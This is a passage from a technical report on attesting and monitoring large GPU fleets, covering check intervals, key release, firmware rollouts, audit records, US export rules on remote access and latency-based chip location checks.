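Under MITRE's rule, one failed GPU fails the whole server, so a false failure on one GPU also cuts off the other seven. Suppose a training job uses all 3,072 Blackwell accelerators and stops whenever any server fails. With checks every minute, false failures would stop it about once every 33 minutes. With hourly checks, they would stop it about once every 33 hours. That is still frequent for a large job, so the operator needs a way to filter out false failures.

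An immediate second check would remove most random false failures. If the two results are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10 billion, so the whole fleet would see a double false failure about once every two years, even with checks every minute. The system should keep the first result even if the second check passes, because an intruder might have restored the right firmware in between.

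Many false failures share a cause. If the operator installs new firmware before the verifier has the reference values for it, every updated GPU will fail attestation no matter how often it is checked, and a gradual rollout could take servers out of service one after another. The operator should confirm that one updated server passes attestation before updating the rest.

### Which intervals to choose

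The right interval depends on how quickly something can change, how much damage it can do in the meantime and how much each check costs. For the example fleet, I would start with these:

| What to check | How often | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Every minute | As soon as the driver reports a serious error |
| Topology | Every 15 minutes | After a restart or cabling work, and before a large job |
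| Firmware | Every hour | After every restart, and before releasing a key |
| Identity | Every day | On delivery and after any repair or move |

Health data needs the shortest reporting interval because faults occur every day and can slow or stop a job within minutes. Reading a counter also adds little overhead, and an unusual temperature reading doesn't have to cut off anyone's access. The slow active tests should stay on a separate schedule.

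Connections change less often, mostly when a link fails or somebody moves a cable or tray. Comparing the full connection graph every 15 minutes is enough if the health readings already cover errors on individual links. The check before a large job matters more, since one bad link can delay thousands of GPUs. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets*, describes a platform from October 2026 that builds such a graph from telemetry, including switches, cables and the jobs that run on them. An operator can use it to trace a slow job to a particular part, but should still compare the graph with its own record of intended connections.

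New firmware takes effect only when the component restarts, so the check after each restart is the most important one. The hourly check guards against an intruder who controls the host and might hide the restart. It would catch the six-hour downgrade every time and produce fewer than one false failure a day on the Blackwell servers.

A chip's identity changes only if someone physically replaces it, so a daily check is enough. The same signed report covers firmware and identity, so the operator gets an hourly identity check on the Blackwells without running a separate one. For the AMD accelerators, and for any Hoppers it can't attest, the operator should read the serial numbers and firmware versions every hour through both the host and the BMC. Those readings are unsigned, but any disagreement between them is worth investigating.

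The checks shouldn't all run on the hour. Spreading them out avoids a sudden load on the verifier, and some should come at random times so that an intruder can't work around the schedule. If random checks come once every T on average, the chance of catching a change that lasts for a time d is

1 − e^(−d/T)

An intruder who knows the hourly schedule could make a 30-minute change between two checks and avoid detection every time. Adding random checks that average one an hour gives a 39% chance of catching that change. The operator can run the random checks with on-demand attestation, but they double the total number of checks and therefore the number of false failures.

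### Whether continuous reporting is better

For chips that can report, continuous reporting is much better than a yearly audit at catching short changes and keeping the inventory current, though more reports don't always provide more evidence.

#### Gaps between samples

A system that checks every minute can miss changes made between checks. An intruder could alter a kernel table just after one check and restore it 40 seconds later. Shorter intervals make this harder but don't rule it out.

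Logs catch short-lived programs better than more frequent snapshots do. MITRE's runtime layer includes records of programs that have started since the last check, so a program that ran for ten seconds can still leave an entry. Spina and colleagues warn that an intruder can attach code to kernel functions without changing the tables that the basic checks measure, so those checks miss the attack however often they run. Finding the attached code requires a separate list of active attachments, and an operator who doesn't collect one has to disclose the gap.

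#### An agent on the machine it reports on

Fleet Intelligence's agent runs on the host, so someone who controls the host can stop it or change its unsigned readings. The agent's source code is open, but that doesn't prove that a particular server runs an unmodified copy.

NVIDIA's infrastructure controller, NICo, manages servers on the assumption that "the machine is untrustworthy", and NVIDIA requires all of NICo's monitoring to bypass the server's operating system. The monitoring usually goes through the BMC, which can also deliver signed evidence, as NVIDIA documents for switch trays.

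BMCs have flaws too. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and nine working exploits. An operator is better off reading important values through both the host and the BMC, since an intruder then has to control both to keep the readings consistent.

#### Fresh signatures on old measurements

A device can freshly sign hashes that it recorded at startup. NVIDIA writes that its agent obtains measurements "at run time", but that could mean only that the GPU signs them then. NVIDIA doesn't say in the announcement whether the GPU hashes its firmware again for each report. If the GPU doesn't, repeated reports between restarts would show little more about the firmware than the first one did, and they wouldn't reveal code that an intruder changed in the GPU's memory after startup.

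The later reports still show that the same chip is present and that it hasn't restarted with different firmware. They also let the verifier notice if NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. But hourly reports do this nearly as well as reports every minute. Before scheduling more frequent checks, the operator should ask the chip maker which measurements the device repeats while running.

#### Dependence on one supplier

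With Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA makes the chip, publishes the reference values, runs the verifier and hosts the dashboard. A mistake at NVIDIA could therefore affect every step, and an outage could leave the whole fleet without new results. The effect of an outage depends on the interval between checks. If a system marks a server as untrusted after two intervals without a new result, a three-minute outage would make the whole fleet untrusted if checks ran every minute, while hourly checks would tolerate an outage of nearly an hour even in the worst case.

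The operator can reduce its dependence on NVIDIA. NVIDIA says its command-line tool can verify GPU evidence locally, and Intel offers a separate verification service. Both still need NVIDIA's reference values, so they protect against some outages and errors but not against a wrong value from NVIDIA. Buying chips from several makers wouldn't solve this, because verifying each chip would still depend on its maker's reference values.

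#### Exposure of fleet data

A minute-by-minute record of power and utilisation can show when a company starts a large training job, how long it runs and how often its hardware fails. Fleet Intelligence sends this information to NVIDIA, which supplies the company and may also supply its competitors. Anyone who broke into the service could learn about many fleets at once.

NVIDIA originally presented the service as optional, with an open-source agent that customers install themselves and can inspect. It also said that its GPUs have no kill switches or hardware tracking, which addresses fears about what NVIDIA could do to the chips but not concerns about what it learns from the telemetry. However, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will require neocloud providers outside the United States to use the service.

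Customers who have a choice can limit what they share. The agent can leave metrics, events or machine details out of its exports, and in offline mode it writes to local files and sends nothing to NVIDIA. A company can keep the detailed telemetry in its own system and give outsiders only the results they need. The company then loses NVIDIA's dashboard and signed reports, and has to run the monitoring itself.

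## Acting on failed, stale and missing reports

The operator and its tenants should agree in advance on what each outcome of a check will trigger. There are four possible outcomes. A pass or a fail is a verdict on fresh evidence. A stale result means that the server still sends reports but its last valid verdict is too old, perhaps because the verifier is down or somebody turned attestation off. A missing report means that the server has stopped sending reports.

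These rules would suit the example fleet:

| Evidence | Pass | Fail | Stale | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Accept jobs | Refuse keys, stop jobs and find out which chip is there | Recheck before the next key release or tenant | Refuse keys and look for the chip |
| Firmware | Release keys | Refuse keys and recheck at once; stop jobs after a second failure | Refuse new keys; stop confidential jobs after an agreed limit | Refuse new keys at once; treat as a failure after two intervals |
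| Connections | Accept large jobs | Keep the server out of large jobs; treat an unknown device as an identity failure | Recheck before the next large job | Keep the server out of large jobs |
| Health | Accept jobs | Log a single corrected memory error; quarantine the server after repeated uncorrected ones | Send no new jobs | Send no new jobs; move existing ones after five minutes |

The two responses to memory errors are NVIDIA's examples for NVSentinel, its tool for taking faulty GPU servers out of use. The response in the firmware row is slightly more lenient than MITRE's draft framework, which ends trust at the first failed platform check. In the firmware row, the server gets no keys during the recheck, but its jobs run for a few seconds longer.

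According to NVIDIA's terms, its certificate service can also return "unknown" instead of "valid" or "revoked". The key server should treat "unknown" like a stale result and release no new keys.

### Who decides, and what happens to running jobs

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the owner of an AI model sets the conditions for releasing the model's key, a key-release authority enforces them, and the operator runs the machines. The operator can switch off a server on its own, but it can't override a refusal to release the key. These roles are no longer separate if the operator also administers the key server. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design doesn't stop.

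NVSentinel can remove running jobs immediately, let them finish, or remove them after a time limit (NVIDIA). A time limit works well for most health faults because a training job can save its progress first. After a confirmed firmware or identity failure, the operator should stop the job immediately, and the tenant should distrust everything the job produced since the server last passed its checks, including saved progress. With hourly checks, that is about an hour of work. The tenant can identify that work only if the operator promptly reports which server failed, which check it failed and when it last passed.

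Spina and colleagues recommend moving the workload to a replacement machine rather than repairing the failed one in place. The replacement must pass its own full attestation. They want more human involvement in recovery when the failure is more severe, so an operator might automate the response to a hung driver but not to altered firmware.

### When a server goes silent

A server that sends no report may have crashed, lost its network connection or come under an intruder's control. If missing reports had no consequences, an intruder about to fail a check could block the report. MITRE's draft therefore treats a missing report as a failure.

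Kubernetes instead waits before removing work from a server that stops reporting. In OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes, the controller checks each server's status every 10 seconds by default. If the controller loses contact with a server for a set period, it sends the server no new work and schedules the existing work for removal five minutes later. According to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, Kubernetes also treats a whole zone as unhealthy when 55% of its servers are not ready, and then slows or stops removals. This makes sense because hundreds of servers that stop reporting at the same time probably share a network fault, and their jobs may be fine.

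Suppose a management switch fails for four minutes and cuts off reports from 64 servers. A rule that stops jobs after two minutes without a report would interrupt work on the servers' 512 healthy accelerators. Waiting five minutes would avoid that interruption, but it would give an intruder on any of those servers five minutes without checks.

The operator can combine the two approaches. Refusing a new key causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so the key server should do it at the first missed report. Stopping a job is more disruptive, so the operator can take a few minutes to query the baseboard management controller (BMC) first. If the operator is more lenient when many servers go silent at once, that leniency should apply only to stopping jobs. Otherwise an intruder could silence a whole zone to get a key for one server.

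Removing a job from the schedule doesn't guarantee that it has stopped. Kubernetes can start a replacement elsewhere, but it can't end a program on a server it can't reach. The operator has to cut power to that server to be certain the job has stopped.

### Releasing the key only after a pass

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a company can run its model on someone else's servers without giving the operator the key:

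1. The model's owner builds and signs a virtual machine image, encrypts the model and sends the key to a key server with the conditions for its release.
2. The operator starts that image on a server in confidential mode.
3. The verifier attests the host processor, the GPU and the virtual machine's own software, as described earlier. The key server checks the verdict and who is asking.
4. The key server sends the key through an encrypted channel. The virtual machine decrypts the model in protected memory and starts to accept requests.

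A stolen disk is therefore useless without a machine that passes attestation. But the scheme doesn't protect the model from a flaw in the software that runs it.

Operators should test refusals as well as successes. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* uses a harmless sample key and lists cases in which the virtual machine must not receive a key, such as an unapproved image, altered launch settings or a GPU outside confidential mode. A key server outage must also end in refusal.

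### What revocation can and cannot undo

Attestation typically happens once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. If the model's owner later disables the key, the expected result in NVIDIA's tests is that decryption fails the next time the machine starts.

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* documents a similar delay for encrypted disks. When a customer attaches a disk, AWS uses the customer's main key to decrypt a second key, which stays in the server's hardware. Disabling the main key doesn't affect the attached disk, but the next attempt to attach it fails.

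| Situation after revocation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Another server requests the key | The key server refuses |
| The current server restarts | It can't decrypt the model |
| The model is already in memory | It keeps running until someone stops it |
| An intruder has copied the key or the model | The copy still works |

A model already in GPU memory can go on answering questions after the workload loses its keys. Spina and colleagues write that a workload "effectively becomes inert" once it loses its keys, which is true of a workload that has to keep requesting them.

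The model's owner can shorten the delay by adding a program inside the virtual machine to ask for permission every hour and shut the model down if it gets none. This fails if an intruder has altered the program, and a long outage at the key server would stop a healthy service. Spina and colleagues suggest a similar limit for the credentials that services use to identify themselves to each other. These should last no more than two or three times the attestation interval, or two to three hours with hourly checks.

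Clearing a GPU's "ready" setting is a poor way to pause it. NVIDIA warns that the driver then fails to load, and that only resetting the entire virtual machine fixes this.

### Updating firmware on 512 servers

Updated servers fail attestation if the verifier lacks their new reference values, so NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires those values before any production key goes out. Suppose the fleet's 512 Hopper servers run in confidential mode. The update could go as follows:

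1. **Capture the new values.** The operator updates one spare server and compares its measurements with NVIDIA's manifests. NVIDIA publishes a separate manifest for each version of the GPU driver, video BIOS, network card firmware and switch firmware, as IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows, so the operator has to confirm that each one it needs is available.
2. **Approve them.** Each tenant adds the new values to its key-release policy. The operator then confirms that the updated server receives a test key and that a server with unapproved firmware doesn't.
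3. **Update in stages.** The operator updates the spare server first, then 15 more, then 112, then the last 384. Every server in a stage has to restart and pass before the next stage begins. Meanwhile, the verifier accepts both versions.
4. **Keep the old values for rollback, with an expiry date.** The operator should check beforehand that the hardware allows a return, because NVIDIA blocks some downgrades.
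5. **Retire the old values.** When all 512 servers have run steadily for a week or so, the tenants remove the old values from their policies. Servers that were switched off during the update need the new firmware before they return.

| Skipped step | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Capturing or approving new values | Every updated server fails, up to 4,096 healthy GPUs |
| Staging | A bad update reaches all 512 servers before anyone notices |
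| Keeping rollback values | Servers that return to the old version fail too |
| Retiring old values | An intruder can reinstall vulnerable firmware and still pass |

The last mistake is the hardest to notice because it causes no alarms. The six-hour downgrade in the audit example would pass every hourly check.

NVIDIA's guides differ on who controls the reference values. The *Trust & Threat Model* gives that control to the key-release authority, while the Kubernetes edition of *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the values. A tenant that distrusts its operator should approve the values itself, because an operator that can register any hash can make altered firmware pass attestation.

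#### Limiting a mass failure

An automatic limit can reduce the damage from a mistake. NVIDIA's *Circuit Breaker* describes one in NVSentinel. If the tool takes 50% of a cluster's GPU servers out of use within five minutes, it stops removing servers until a person resets it.

That default would not help with a forgotten reference value. Suppose the fleet's 896 NVIDIA servers form one cluster and the operator applies the same limit to attestation failures, making it 448 servers in five minutes. If all 512 updated servers fail their evenly spread hourly checks, only about 43 fail in any five minutes. The breaker never trips, and all 512 servers are out of use within an hour. A fixed ceiling of 20 servers, which the tool also supports, would trip it in under two and a half minutes.

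A tripped breaker also keeps recovered servers out of use, so the operator has to respond quickly. A tripped breaker should never loosen the key server's checks, because some of the failures could be real.

### Receiving, repair, return to service and handover

Hardware changes most often at four moments, and each needs its own check:

| Moment | What may be wrong | Check due |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Wrong, counterfeit or used parts | Compare the parts with the order, attest each chip that supports it, record its identifiers and run burn-in tests |
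| Repair | Unrecorded swaps | Record the serial number of every part that leaves or arrives before closing the ticket |
| Return to service | Old firmware on a new part, a loose cable, a fault that remains | Attest again, compare the connections and run an active health test |
| Tenant handover | Altered firmware, leftover data, old accounts on the BMC | Erase the drives, reset the GPUs and BMC accounts, attest the server and let the new tenant repeat the attestation |

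NVSentinel automatically returns a server to use once all its health checks pass, according to NVIDIA's *Fault Quarantine*. That is reasonable after a hung driver but risky after wrong results, since Lei and colleagues found a GPU that passed every offline test and corrupted data again a month later. A person should approve the return of any chip with a history of wrong results.

Handover matters most when tenants rent whole physical servers, because a tenant with administrator access may be able to change the firmware and leave the altered version for the next customer. The operator has to check the BMC and the drives separately from the GPUs. It should also record the dates of the last check under the old tenant and the first under the new one, because if a problem appears later, both tenants will want to know whose rental it began in.

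### Records that an auditor can use

For each attestation and key-release decision, NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* tells operators to log the virtual machine, image version, measurement, policy version, verifier, decision, time and reason for any failure. Keys and customer data stay out of the log. After an emergency stop, the Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* also requires a record of who disabled key release, why, what it affected and how recovery will be approved.

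The operator should also record each chip's identifier and signed evidence, so that an auditor can repeat the check instead of relying on a recorded "pass". The auditor will need the certificates and reference values that were in use at the time, so the operator should remove retired values from the policy but keep them in the archive.

An operator audited yearly needs to keep at least the records since the last audit, and keeping them for two years leaves time for disputes. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since hourly attestation of the 3,072 Blackwell accelerators produces about 540 GB a year if each record takes 20 kB.

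To make later editing detectable, the operator can chain the records together with a hash function H:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, record n)

Changing one record changes every later hash. The operator could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should send the newest hash to the auditor every day. The auditor can then detect changes to older records without needing to see them until it checks them. It can't use the chain to detect a record that the operator never entered, but it can find these omissions from gaps in the reports' sequence numbers.

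These records support several controls in SP 800-53, the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

| Control | Useful record | What the auditor still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| CM-8, system component inventory | The reconciled chip list | Whether the list is complete |
| CM-3, configuration change control | Approvals and test results for each update | Whether the approver was independent |
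| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Attestation verdicts and evidence | Which components nobody measures |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | The hash chain and outside copies | Who can delete or withhold records |
| AU-11, audit record retention | Dated archives | Whether the period meets the operator's obligations |

FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, builds on the same catalogue. The Cloud Security Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix also covers change control, data-centre assets and logging, so an operator can use one set of records for several assessments.

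Spina and colleagues propose going further, with a signed statement for each control, naming the supporting evidence and the time. A failed check would cancel every current statement about that machine. They call this a methodology, not a certification, and limit it to technical controls that software can verify. An auditor still has to examine staff training and incident plans.

### Questions for someone else's programme

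A tenant or auditor can learn a lot from a few specific questions:

1. **What share of all the chips does the programme attest?** The example operator could truthfully say 100% of its Blackwell accelerators outside confidential mode, even if those were only 37.5% of the fleet.
2. **How old is the oldest valid result?** An average can hide it. If 3,071 results average 30 minutes old and one is 90 days old, the overall average is still only 72 minutes.
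3. **How many silences in the last quarter remain unexplained, and how long was the longest?** An answer of zero in a large fleet calls for a look at the raw log.
4. **Which firmware versions does the verifier accept today, and who can add one?** The list should be short, and every old version should have an expiry date.
5. **What happened after the last real failure?** The operator should be able to give the times at which it detected the failure, refused keys, stopped the job and told the tenant.
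6. **When did the key server last refuse a key in a test?** If it never has, nobody knows whether it can.
7. **Does the key server release anything when the verifier is unreachable?** An exception for outages gives an intruder a reason to cause one.
8. **May the assessor choose ten servers now and request new reports with the assessor's own nonces?** Saved answers can't satisfy this request. If the operator refuses, the assessor should record the refusal and the reason given.

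## Reporting where the chips are to suppliers and governments

Some operators also have to report where their chips are to the company that made them and to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security has tightened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to limit the computing power available to companies based in China. Exporters state the destination and customer before a server ships, but the buyer can move it afterwards. Records of the running fleet can show whether the export papers are still accurate.

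Those records also matter because a company can use a chip without owning it. The Bureau concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and repeated that view in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, data centres could therefore sell remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence. A regulator that wants to restrict both shipments and remote access has to know where each chip is and who is using it.

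### From an optional tool to a requirement

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced the service that became Fleet Intelligence, describing it as "opt-in" and "customer-installed". The stated uses included finding overheated GPUs, controlling power costs and keeping software consistent. The announcement didn't mention smuggling or export controls.

Within a year, NVIDIA had made the tool a condition of some kinds of business. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require all neocloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. Its description of the requirement doesn't include a start date or the consequences of refusing. The requirement covers only neoclouds,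 so a foreign bank or university that runs its own GPUs appears to be exempt.

NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is about the size of the largest Meta training system described earlier but a small part of what NVIDIA has sold. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Even if he counted the two dies in each package separately, that is three million packages, and 100,000 is about 3% of them. The share of all NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs must be lower, because the three million excludes Hopper GPUs and more than a year of later sales. Coverage among foreign neoclouds could be higher, and is more useful for judging the requirement.

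NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the location of their products. But its dashboard shows only the location the provider declared, so a provider could move a server to another country and leave the old entry in place.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public can still comment on it. It calls AI chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, following a presidential order. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

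The rule adds two main licence requirements. One depends on who will use the chips, and covers customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China), wherever in the world the data centre is. The other depends on where the chips are going.

| Situation | Licence requirement |
|---|---|
| An exporter knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to D:5 or Macau companies | Needed before shipment |
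| A data centre starts providing that much after it receives the chips | The owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs one |
| A data centre was already doing so before the rule | Needed within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Needed, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets reporting conditions |
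| D:5 or Macau companies use the computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops | The remote-access requirement doesn't apply |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total is about 15,800. A B200's is about 36,000. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 334 B200s, which is 95 of the 512 Hopper servers or 42 of the 384 Blackwell servers in the example fleet.

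The rule adds up a customer's chips across "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between two such sites. The rule also applies to US chips in foreign-made servers.

To comply, the operator has to combine two kinds of record. The inventory shows how many accelerators of each model the operator has and which sites are connected. Contracts, bills and scheduler logs show how much of that capacity each customer can use. The operator then has to find out who owns the customer, which can't be determined from the chips.

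The rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. It also amends the record-keeping section of the export regulations, Part 762, which already requires companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years and produce them when the Bureau asks. The rule's summary doesn't mention location checks, Fleet Intelligence or routine inspections of data centres. For now, the requirement to install the tool comes from NVIDIA.

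Parts of the rule may change, as the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. The firm also thinks some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier remote access could be challenged. NVIDIA supports the rule but wants Congress to authorise it by statute, which would strengthen its legal basis.

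### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further and require a way to check whether exported chips have stayed where they should be. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills the Senate was considering for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

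The bill was not law as of 3 December 2026. That day, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support makes it more likely that chip measures will pass, but Political Wire doesn't name the bills, so it's unclear whether this one will.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". A chip that is already abroad and stays with the same owner would apparently not need one.

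The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which doesn't have to be a tracking device. The options include location signals, statements by companies and periodic inspections. The choice matters because a company's statement is declared evidence, while a well-designed location signal is attested evidence. Two governments could both describe their chips as "verified" under such a law on very different grounds.

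Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case supports the objection. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long, though the department could act sooner.

### Locating a chip by its response time

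A location signal can work without satellite navigation, which is unreliable indoors. It can use landmarks, as the topology certificates do. A landmark sends a message to the chip and times the reply on its own clock. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ 300 km/ms × (reply time − processing time) / 2

The time is divided by two because the signal travels both ways. If the chip's processing time is unknown, the calculation should assume zero, because subtracting too much makes the distance limit too low. For example, if the landmark subtracts 4 ms for processing but the chip needs only 1 ms, a 10 ms reply gives a limit of 900 km when the chip could be 1,350 km away.

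In ordinary optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of its full speed:

| Fastest reply | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through ordinary fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | 1,300 km |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km |

The fibre limit is a good estimate for an honest operator, but a regulator should use the larger figure because radio links and some newer cables carry signals at nearly the full speed of light.

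#### Delays and the position of the landmarks

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a GPU in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Over a direct fibre, the reply could take 3 ms. If the network is busy and the reply takes 15 ms, the speed of light only limits the GPU's distance to 2,250 km, which includes the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore. This measurement can't rule out that the GPU is in China, but it isn't evidence that it is. The landmark should repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, because congestion varies. A deliberate delay widens the limit in the same way.

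If a GPU replies to a server in Singapore within 10 ms, it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The area within range includes Malaysia, Cambodia and parts of Indonesia as well as Singapore, so the reply doesn't show which country the GPU is in. This is enough to detect a move to China, but it isn't precise enough to enforce a licence that names one building.

The same test is much harder to pass near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in about 0.9 ms to rule out a location across the border. Landmarks in several directions help because the chip must be inside all of their circles. Each landmark must also be where the regulator thinks it is. An operator who can secretly move a landmark or control its clock can make a distant chip appear close.

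#### Why the reply needs a device key

If any computer can answer, an operator can have a cheap server in Singapore reply for a GPU in Shenzhen, so the reply has to be signed with a key that only the GPU holds. But signing is slow compared with the times in the table. If a signature takes anywhere from 100 to 120 ms, that 20 ms range alone makes the distance uncertain by 3,000 km.

One solution is to time a simple reply and sign it afterwards:

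1. The GPU generates a secret random number for this exchange only.
2. The landmark sends a nonce and starts its clock.
3. The GPU combines the nonce with its secret in one very fast operation and returns the result. The landmark stops its clock.
4. The GPU reveals the secret and signs it together with the nonce. The landmark checks the signature and confirms that the secret produces the reply it received.

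A relay in Singapore can't compute the reply in step 3 without the secret, so it has to forward the nonce to the GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The round trip takes at least 17 ms, so a 10 ms limit defeats the relay. The test works only if the secret stays inside the GPU, or inside protected software that the operator can't read, until the timed part is over. Otherwise the operator can copy the secret to the relay in advance.

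The attestation steps in NVIDIA's documents include a nonce and a signature but no fast timed reply like this one. Fleet Intelligence couldn't supply even the signed part for the example fleet's 4,096 Hopper GPUs, because it doesn't attest them.

### What location reports leave out

Even a perfect response-time test covers only chips that respond, which a GPU can't do when it is switched off or disconnected. Because a smuggler has to unplug a server to move it, the first sign of smuggling is likely to be that its chips stop responding, not that they respond from the wrong country.

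A chip can stop reporting for many innocent reasons. In the reconciliation of the example fleet, 32 chips were in spare or broken servers that were switched off. The supplier could ask the operator to explain any chip that has not reported for more than a week, and to switch it on or show it to a visitor. If the operator says it has sold the chip, the supplier can ask the new owner to enrol it.

Checking for chips that stop reporting will miss chips that were never enrolled. NVIDIA can look for those in its sales records, but the records may not show who bought the chips from a server maker or reseller. NVIDIA's tool can't attest other makers' accelerators, so a provider could fully meet NVIDIA's requirement and still divert the 1,024 AMD chips in the example fleet.

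An operator can also break the remote-access rule when its chips are where they should be. Suppose the example fleet is in Malaysia and its operator rents 42 Blackwell servers to a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. Even if every GPU is in its recorded slot and passes every location test, the operator needs a licence unless the customer is running a commercial recommender system. Fleet Intelligence can show that those GPUs are busy, but their utilisation doesn't show who is renting them.

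#### What post-shipment visits add

NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are still where they are allowed to be. Like an auditor's visit, these visits can settle cases that software can't. For example, if 16 GPUs have sent no reports since March and the operator says they are spares, someone can go and read their serial numbers.

The two methods work best together, because NVIDIA can use the reporting data to choose which sites to visit. A visit still can't show who uses the GPUs remotely, and a site with advance notice can stage what visitors see.

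NVIDIA has a strong reason to find smuggled chips, but it also earns money from the customers it inspects. A government that relies on NVIDIA's inspections should ask to see the records and visit some sites itself, without letting NVIDIA choose them.

### The dispute over supplier monitoring

Supporters of verification argue that it could allow more exports as well as stop smuggling. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report. The companies, which develop location technology, acknowledged that they would benefit. The argument is still plausible, since a regulator that can check on chips later has less reason to block their export.

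The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and AMD among others, opposes the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, recalls that NVIDIA's representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment (MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America).

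Both could be right. A company that already has signing keys in its GPUs could probably add a timed reply to new models. It is much harder to make that reply reliable near borders, resistant to relays and available on every chip already sold. The association's doubts are therefore stronger against a law that requires precise tracking of all chips than against one that requires only a check on whether a new GPU is thousands of kilometres from its declared site.

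Cloud providers and resellers worry mainly about delay. Richard Rudometkin, of the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He fears the rules will end up "vilifying an entire region", but he supports extra safeguards and would install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. Malaysia's government has told its data centres to comply with the US rules. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow that growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

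Rudometkin's position suggests that a fair test of NVIDIA's requirement is whether providers that install the tool get licences faster in return for the data they hand over. If approvals take just as long, the tool is only an added burden for them.

In December 2025, NVIDIA denied that its GPUs have kill switches, hardware tracking or backdoors and said that customers manage the telemetry. Making the tool compulsory for some providers doesn't contradict these technical claims, but it removes the choice NVIDIA originally offered them. NVIDIA can also put pressure on a provider without a kill switch by withholding partner status or future chips.

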